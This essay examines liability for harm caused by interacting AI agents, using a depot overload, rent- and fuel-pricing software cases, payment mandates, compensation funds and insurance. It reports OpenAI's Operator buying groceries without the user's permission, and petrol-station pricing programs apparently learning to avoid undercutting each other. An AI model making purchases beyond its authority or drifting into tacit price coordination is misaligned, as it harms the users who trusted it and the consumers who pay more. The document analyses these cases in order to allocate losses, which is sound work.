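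The companies could not defend themselves by saying that everyone did the same. Judge Learned Hand rejected this defense in 1932, in a case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so they missed the weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios then, but Hand held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. Each owner was responsible for following the custom of sailing without a radio, even though nobody had set it.

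Governments can also replace a harmful norm with a written rule for everyone who makes the equipment. Since 2022, Britain has required new home car chargers to wait a random time of up to ten minutes before responding to a price change. This protects the national grid from the surge that would occur if thousands of cars started charging in the same second. The rule would not have saved the clinic's medicine, because all ten vans would still have been charging together ten minutes later. Saving it would have required a limit on the total power the vans drew from the line.

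## Sharing the loss among everyone who used the layer

A victim can win in court and still not be paid. Suppose a court finds the booking firm 60% responsible for the clinic's $90,000 loss and each of the ten delivery companies 4% responsible. The firm then owes $54,000 and each company owes $3,600, but the firm is a small software business with no insurance and no money.

### When one party cannot pay

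Under several liability, each party is liable only for its own share, so the clinic collects $36,000 from the delivery companies and never recovers the other $54,000. Under joint and several liability, it can collect the full $90,000 from one company, which then recovers only $32,400 from the other nine. Some legal systems spread a bankrupt party's share among the others, so each company pays $9,000.

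| Rule | The clinic loses | The company it sues pays | Each other company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $54,000 | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| Joint and several liability | $0 | $57,600 | $3,600 |
| Joint and several liability, with the bankrupt share spread | $0 | $9,000 | $9,000 |

*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), which the European Commission requested from the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, compares two approaches for cases where nobody can tell which party caused the harm. Each party can be liable in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm, or each can be liable for the full amount. Proportional liability is fairer to the parties as a whole, but the victim has to collect from each of them and bears the risk that any one is insolvent. The group would normally let the victim claim the full amount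 from any liable party. The others would then each owe the party that paid only their own share.

At the depot, there is a good reason to put the risk of the booking firm's bankruptcy on the delivery companies. They chose the firm and could have asked whether it was insured, while the clinic had no dealings with it.

But joint liability can drive out small participants, leaving the layer to serve only large firms. A bakery with one electric van might face a bill larger than the van's value because a software firm it barely knew had failed. The bakery could stop using the layer, or the other companies might refuse to share a depot with businesses too poor to contribute.

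Several American states have compromised by making a defendant jointly liable only if its share is large. The share must be more than 50% in Texas and at least 60% in New Jersey. In either state the booking firm would owe the clinic the full $90,000, while the bakery would owe only its $3,600. This protects the bakery, but the clinic is again $54,000 short if the firm is bankrupt. Such a threshold therefore works well only if the law also makes layer operators carry insurance or set money aside.

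The loss could instead fall on a single party. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, recommends strict liability for high-risk AI systems, centred on a single responsible operator. The expert group proposed placing strict liability on whichever of two operators has more control over the risk. The "frontend" operator decides to use a technology and benefits from it, while the "backend" operator continuously defines its features and supports it. A delivery company resembles the frontend operator and the booking firm the backend one, so the test points to the booking firm. The clinic would then have a simple claim, but only against the booking firm, which cannot pay.

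Participants can also be victims. If a delivery company lost refrigerated parcels in the same power cut, the expert group would judge the company's part in the accident by the same standards as everyone else's. Under the shares above, the company's claim would shrink by 4%.

### Suppliers that answer as a unit

The expert group also proposed a rule for victims who can prove that at least one part of a system caused the damage in a way that creates liability, but not which company supplied that part. If the companies cooperated, by contract or in a similar way, to provide parts of a "commercial and technological unit", all the companies that might be responsible would be jointly and severally liable.

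The group gives the example of a smart alarm from company A that works with a home system from company B. A technician, C, installs both, and they run on software from company D. During a burglary, the alarm fails to alert the police. A, B and D have detailed contracts about how their parts work together and how to market them. If the homeowner can rule out the technician and outside causes, she can sue A, B and D together, even if she cannot tell whose part failed.

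An internet provider whose connection briefly dropped would normally stay outside the unit, because the alarm would work with any provider. The provider could be included if the companies had sold the connection as part of the package. The group would consider whether the companies marketed the parts together, how much the parts depend on one another technically, and how specific or exclusive the combination is.

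One reason for the rule is that the homeowner could have sued a single manufacturer if she had bought an old-fashioned alarm. Without the rule, a company could also split its product among several suppliers to make faults harder to trace. And unlike their customer, the suppliers can test their parts together and agree beforehand who will pay for what.

The unit also matters when the parties divide the loss among themselves. Suppose the depot's owner pays the clinic and a court holds that the charger maker, its software supplier and its cloud provider were together 30% responsible. If the three form a unit, the owner can recover the whole 30%, or $27,000, from any one of them and leave them to divide it.

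The rule does not solve the depot case, because it is clear which part failed. The ten delivery companies are also not a unit, since they do not market anything together and any of them could leave without affecting the others. The booking firm and the charger maker might be a unit if they sold their products as a package.

Open protocols make such units rarer. The easier it is to replace one company's agent with another's, the less specific the combination is, and the more each agent resembles the internet provider in the example. An orchestrator that picks a different forecasting agent every day forms no lasting combination with any of them. So the rule works best for closed sets of products from a few suppliers, where the fault is often easiest to trace anyway.

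### Landlords and their pricing software

American tenants and authorities have taken legal action against both the provider of a shared system and the companies that used it. RealPage sells software that recommends rents for apartments. According to the US government's complaint, as Common Dreams quotes it, competing landlords agreed to give RealPage nonpublic information about their rents and lease terms, which it used to train and run the software. Newsday reports that the software makes new recommendations every day and that landlords do not have to follow them. The Justice Department also alleged that some features limited price cuts and aligned competitors' prices, and that RealPage hosted meetings where competitors shared sensitive information.

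Tenants began suing RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators in late 2022, according to Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth $359,925,000. The official claims website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, lists landlords and property managers that settled, but not RealPage. The settling companies deny wrongdoing but agreed to change their business practices. Anyone who rented an apartment in a property licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025 can claim a payment.

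The government's own settlement with RealPage, which it filed in November 2025 for a court's approval, contains no damages and no admission of wrongdoing. It would change the shared system instead:

- When recommending a rent, the software could no longer use competitors' nonpublic data.
- RealPage could train it only on nonpublic data at least twelve months old.
- Its models could not estimate effects for any area smaller than a state.
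- RealPage would have to remove or redesign the features that limited price cuts or aligned prices.
- A court-appointed monitor would check compliance, and RealPage would help the government's case against landlords.

The American Antitrust Institute, a research and advocacy group, doubted that limits on data would be enough. In its comments to the government, AAI (2026) noted that RealPage could still recommend above-market prices, and that the government itself had alleged that the recommendations raise market prices even when landlords do not accept them. Lee Hepner, an antitrust lawyer, made a similar objection in Common Dreams: "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!" Old data makes it harder to match a competitor's current rent, but if two landlords follow the same software, its rules can move their rents together whatever data it uses, just as the booking layer's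 signal moved ten agents that shared no data.

Several states have continued their own cases. Blackstone's subsidiary LivCor agreed to pay nine of them $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. RealPage has argued that its federal settlement leaves the states with nothing to sue over. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that the states asked the court to reject that argument.

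None of these payments measures how much harm a particular landlord did. US competition law makes conspirators jointly and severally liable for three times the victims' losses, and since a Supreme Court ruling in 1981, one who pays cannot recover a share from the others. Suppose ten landlords cost their tenants $100 million, which the law triples to $300 million. If nine settle for $60 million in total, the tenth could owe the remaining $240 million, so even a landlord that thinks it has a good defence may settle early. The rule gives victims great bargaining power, but it would be harsh to apply it to accidents in which nobody conspired.

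### When sharing software is lawful

Companies do not break competition law merely by buying the same pricing software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests sued a software company and several hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that used its price recommendations. On appeal, the guests no longer claimed that the hotels had agreed with one another, but argued that the hotels' separate licences for the software, taken together, had reduced competition. A federal appeal court rejected this argument in August 2025 because the software did not pass one hotel's confidential information to another, and each hotel remained free to set its own prices.

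The two cases differ mainly in what the competitors allegedly put into the system, so a practical rule for layer operators is to keep each customer's confidential data separate. A marketplace's users also have reason to ask what the operator does with their data.

California has since made such claims easier to bring. AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers "common pricing algorithms", meaning methods that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data to influence prices. It forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and forbids pressuring anyone to adopt the algorithm's recommended price. The definition is not limited to confidential data, so the law would still cover a system that replaced private rents with public ones. A plaintiff's complaint also no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent decisions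 by the defendants. But a claim based only on using the algorithm still requires an agreement.

### Higher fuel prices without an agreement

Petrol stations in Germany may have raised prices together without one. They have to report every price change to a public database, and pricing software became widely available to them around 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) used the database to study how the stations' margins changed, meaning the difference between what they charged for fuel and what they paid for it.

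The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a nearby competitor. If several of these changed at about the same time, they treated the station as having adopted the software. A station might have adopted it because its margins were already changing. To reduce this problem, they predicted each station's adoption from adoption across its whole brand, since a head office's decision depends less on conditions at one station.

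Margins rose by about 9% on average at adopting stations that had local competitors, but not at those without any. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by about 28% if both did. The increase began roughly a year after both had adopted, which suggests that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other.

The comparison between one adopter and two is the most persuasive part. If the software had only helped a station to forecast demand, a lone adopter should have gained too. The main weakness is that the researchers inferred who had adopted the software. They also could not see whether neighbouring stations used the same supplier, so some apparently independent decisions might have come from one shared product.

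Fernández Ashman and colleagues mention similar reports about large online retailers in the Netherlands and Belgium. In such cases a customer may have nobody to sue, because the stations made no promises to each other and reacting to a competitor's public price is normally lawful. Joint liability does not help, because it applies only when at least one party is liable.

The individual losses are also tiny. If the margin is 10 cents a litre, a 28% rise in it adds 2.8 cents a litre, or $1.40 on a 50-litre tank. Nobody would sue over that, although a town's drivers might together lose a large sum every year. A competition authority could help them more by changing the market's rules than a court could by dividing the damages. It could, for instance, limit how often stations may raise prices.

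### What contracts can move

Companies that share a layer can agree in advance who will bear a loss. Gabison and Xian recommend this for systems with several companies' agents and suggest, for example, tying each party's liability to the value of its contract. A delivery company that buys a fifth of the depot's power might agree to bear a fifth of the users' share of any loss. This formula is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for who could have prevented the accident.

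The standard terms for AI products mostly limit what the supplier pays:

- **Free frameworks and protocols:** Microsoft's Agent Framework and the Agent2Agent protocol come with common open-source licences, under which users take the software as it is and its authors accept almost no liability. Agent2Agent's licence adds that a company offering its own customers a warranty must protect the protocol's contributors from any claims that result.
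- **Paid models:** in 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms each generally capped the supplier's liability at what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Both companies also promised an indemnity, meaning that they would cover certain claims against the customer, but mainly claims that the product had infringed somebody's copyright or similar rights.
- **Marketplaces:** Amazon's cloud marketplace began listing AI agents in July 2025. The buyer's contract for an agent is with its seller, and Amazon is not the supplier.

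These terms suit a customer whose agent writes a bad report but suit shared layers poorly, because the possible harm has little to do with the price. If the booking firm charges each delivery company $100 a month, a year's fees from all ten come to $12,000, less than a seventh of the clinic's loss.

A liability cap or an indemnity does not bind the clinic, which signed nothing, but it can affect who finally pays. Suppose the booking firm is solvent after all, and a delivery company has paid the clinic the full $90,000. When the company asks the firm to pay its $54,000 share, the firm may point to a contract that limits its liability to each customer to $1,200. Depending on how a court reads that clause, the company could be left with most of the firm's share. Similarly, if the ten companies had agreed to indemnify the firm for claims arising from their vans' charging, the firm could pay the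 clinic and bill them. The firm, which left out the cap on power, would then lose nothing and have little reason to add one.

A company that joins a layer should therefore check the layer's limits on claims between participants as carefully as the price, and also check where disputes would be heard. Under ten separate contracts, disputes over one accident can go to ten different courts or arbitrators, who may reach inconsistent findings. A layer with common rules, an arrangement Reid and colleagues call federated governance, could require every participant to accept one procedure, hand over its records by a fixed date and pay a provisional share of the loss while the investigation continues.

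### Payment rules for agents

Payment companies already have detailed rules for dividing losses, and some are adapting their systems to agents. The need for this became obvious in February 2025, when OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without his permission. Haykel (2025) notes in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that the reporter had logged the agent into his grocery account but had never authorised it to buy anything by itself. OpenAI's safeguards against such purchases failed.

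US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50. The card networks' rules usually make the merchant bear the loss from online fraud, but the cardholder's bank often bears it if the bank verified the buyer. An agent makes "unauthorised" harder to define, because a bank might argue that a customer who gave an agent access to an account had authorised whatever the agent bought.

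Google's Agent Payments Protocol, launched in September 2025 with more than 60 other organisations, addresses this with signed records called mandates. In the original design, a customer who is present for the purchase signs a cart mandate for the exact items and price. To have the agent buy something later, the customer signs an intent mandate that sets limits, such as a dozen eggs for no more than $10 before Friday. A payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved.

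If the reporter had signed that intent mandate, the record would show that a $31.43 purchase exceeded it. If he had signed a mandate for up to $40, the record would show that he had allowed the purchase, and he would probably have to pay. The mandates are evidence, but the card networks' rules and the law still determine who bears the loss.

The payment rules work because a mistaken payment usually has one step that departed from somebody's instructions, but a failure caused by agents interacting may have no such step. Suppose a thousand agents each have a valid mandate to buy a concert ticket for up to $300, and the ticket site's pricing program responds to the rush by raising every price from $80 to $300. Every purchase is within its mandate, so the payment rules leave the loss with the fans.

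### A fund for harm that nobody can trace

In *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the legal scholars Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner propose different rules for different ways of using AI. A company whose program acts as its assistant would be liable for the program much as it would be for an employee. When people and programs act so closely together that nobody can separate their decisions, the enterprise behind them would be liable. When harm comes from many interconnected algorithms and nobody can trace it to any of them, a fund that the industry pays for would cover it.

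Their fund would suit the German petrol stations better than the depot, where everybody can see which agents and which rule caused the overload. A fund could still help the clinic by paying quickly while the companies argue, and by paying even if the booking firm is bankrupt.

Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, discusses similar funds for harm by AI agents. Under these no-fault schemes, a victim would have to show only that the harm occurred and that the scheme covers it. The American programme for vaccine injuries works this way and has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s. A fund for agents would need a schedule of payments for each kind of harm, such as unauthorised purchases or business interruption. Haykel suggests starting with a narrow area, such as unauthorised transactions by financial agents above a minimum amount.

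The expert group was more cautious and saw no need for new compensation funds if the ordinary liability rules work properly, except to cover harm by unidentified or uninsured technology wherever insurance is compulsory. European countries already have such funds for people injured by unidentified or uninsured drivers. The group also suggested treating people seriously injured by cybercrime like victims of violent crime, who can receive state compensation. *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a critique by Andrea Bertolini and Francesca Episcopo, faults the group for giving too little attention to compulsory insurance and compensation funds.

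Haykel raises three objections to no-fault funds, and an example shows how serious two of them are. Suppose 200 depots like the clinic's neighbour form a fund. Half have a cap on total power and a 0.2% chance each year of an overload that does $90,000 of damage. The other half have no cap and a 3.8% chance. The expected cost is $180 a year for a depot with a cap and $3,420 for one without. If all the depots pay the same, each owes $1,800 a year.

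| | Depot with a cap | Depot without a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage per year | $180 | $3,420 |
| Equal contribution | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Contribution based on risk | $180 | $3,420 |

Equal contributions make careful depots subsidise careless ones. If membership is voluntary, the careful hundred will leave, and the others' contributions will nearly double.

Pooling also weakens the reason to take care, a problem economists call moral hazard. A depot that installs a cap saves the fund $3,240 a year, but with equal contributions its bill falls by only about $16, so a $2,000 cap is a bad investment for the depot. If contributions depend on risk, the depot keeps the whole saving and recovers the cost in under eight months.

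The third objection is harder to answer, because setting contributions by risk requires records of past losses, and few exist for AI agents. Haykel proposes that the federal government collect incident reports, which would gradually supply the data. Until then, a fund could base contributions on features that clearly affect risk, such as whether a layer has a cap or an automatic pause, even if nobody knows exactly how much they affect it.

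### How clearing houses share a loss

Financial markets have long used shared funds that avoid some of these problems. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade, so that each is paid even if the other goes bankrupt. Every member deposits collateral against its own trades and contributes to a default fund. If a member fails to pay, the clearing house normally covers the loss in a fixed order: first with everything the failed member deposited, then with some of the clearing house's own capital, and only then with the other members' contributions. If that is not enough, it can usually demand a limited further payment from each surviving member.

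The order was tested in September 2018, when Einar Aas, a Norwegian who traded electricity contracts for himself, could not cover his losses on bets on German and Nordic power prices. His deposits fell short by €114 million. Nasdaq's clearing house in Stockholm paid €7 million of that, and the other members' contributions covered the remaining €107 million, nearly two-thirds of the fund for that market. The Swedish regulator later fined the clearing house 300 million kronor for failings the case exposed.

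The fund worked as intended, since the people on the other side of Aas's trades received their money. But members that had nothing to do with his bets paid about fifteen times as much as the company that had admitted him and set his collateral. An operator that bears so little of a loss has less reason to supervise its members.

A fund for the depot could use a similar order with a larger contribution from the operator:

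| Order | Clearing house | Depot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The failed member's deposits | The deposit of any company whose agent broke a rule |
| 2 | Part of the clearing house's capital | The booking firm's own money, up to a substantial fixed amount |
| 3 | Other members' contributions | The shared fund |
| 4 | A limited further demand on members | A limited further demand on the delivery companies |

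When every agent has kept to the rules, the first row is empty and the booking firm pays first, so it has a strong reason to add the cap. A fixed limit in the fourth row also answers the objection about small participants better than joint liability can, because the bakery would know before joining how much it could lose at most.

The comparison with clearing houses is imperfect because a missed payment is obvious, while people can argue for years about whether a market of AI agents has harmed anyone. Clearing-house members also mainly protect one another, and they all joined voluntarily. The delivery companies might see little reason to create a fund for their neighbours unless the law required it.

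### What insurers will cover

Each company at the depot could also buy its own insurance, but ordinary business policies may cover less than their owners assume. In January 2026, Fernández Ashman and colleagues reported that the insurers Great American, AIG and W. R. Berkley were looking to exclude AI-related liabilities caused by systemic risks. That month, Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, made available optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm from generative AI. A delivery company whose policy includes such a clause might have no cover for its agent's part in the overload.

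Some insurers sell specialist policies for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for companies sued over an AI tool's mistakes. The cover applies when the tool performs worse than expected, for instance when a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links insurance for agents to an audit against a safety standard it developed, which is one way to make premiums reflect risk.

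A policy that pays when an agent underperforms is of little use after an interaction failure, because every agent may have performed as expected, as the ten depot agents did. A company that relies on a shared layer would need insurance that pays for the harm even if its own agent had no fault.

Insurers have good reason to hesitate over shared layers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 depots, each with a 1% chance a year of a $90,000 loss. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $900,000 in total. If all the depots respond to one national price signal, they may all overload on the same afternoon, on average once every hundred years. The average annual cost is the same, but in the year of the overload the insurer owes $90 million. It would have to hold far more capital, charge more or refuse the business.

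The expert group notes that losses of this size may need a partnership between insurers and the state, as with American nuclear power plants. Each plant's operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, the operators of all the country's reactors must contribute. Under a similar arrangement for large coordination layers, insurers would cover ordinary accidents, and shared contributions would be kept for the rare event that affects everyone.

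The group considers compulsory insurance most suitable where harm is frequent or severe and operators could not pay compensation by themselves. But if no insurer will sell the required policy, the requirement effectively bans operators from running the system. The group suggests capping the operator's liability or accepting other financial guarantees instead. A cap makes the risk easier to insure, but victims of the worst accidents recover only part of their losses unless a fund pays the rest.

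### Who would pay in, and when a fund would pay out

The depot's companies could combine these methods. The booking firm would carry compulsory insurance and pay the first part of every loss. The firm and the delivery companies would also pay into a fund, each according to the risk it controls. The firm's contribution would depend on whether its layer caps the total, staggers charging and keeps proper records. A delivery company's contribution would depend on how much power it books when the line is nearly full. A company that charges at three in the morning should pay almost nothing, because it adds very little to the danger.

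The trigger should be measurable without deciding who was at fault. At the depot, it could be a meter reading above the line's rating, followed by damage to a neighbour's property. The clinic would send the fund proof of its $90,000 loss and would not have to identify any agent. In an online marketplace, the trigger might be a price that moves outside a published range. Harm that leaves no measurable trace would still need an investigation, for example when two petrol stations' programs slowly learn to avoid competition.

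A fund can pay victims quickly and still recover the money from whoever was at fault. Haykel points to the American fund for oil spills, which compensates victims when the responsible company cannot or will not pay, then tries to recover the money from that company. The depot's fund could pay the clinic in the same way, then pursue the owner of an agent that had broken the 100 kW limit, or a booking firm that had ignored a warning about the line. Haykel also suggests offering companies immunity from lawsuits if they accept outside audits and join a fund. That would be reasonable for the delivery companies, which had little control over the total. The booking firm could still leave the cap out, so limiting its liability would be safer than giving it full immunity.

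Collecting the money is easy when one firm can refuse access to anyone who has not paid. An open protocol has no such firm, and companies that stay out of the fund can still add to the harm. A government would have to put a levy on something users cannot avoid buying. It could add one to the price of each new charger, for example, but a one-time levy would charge careful and careless users the same amount. This would not work for agents that deal only in data and money, because they need no particular equipment that a government could tax.
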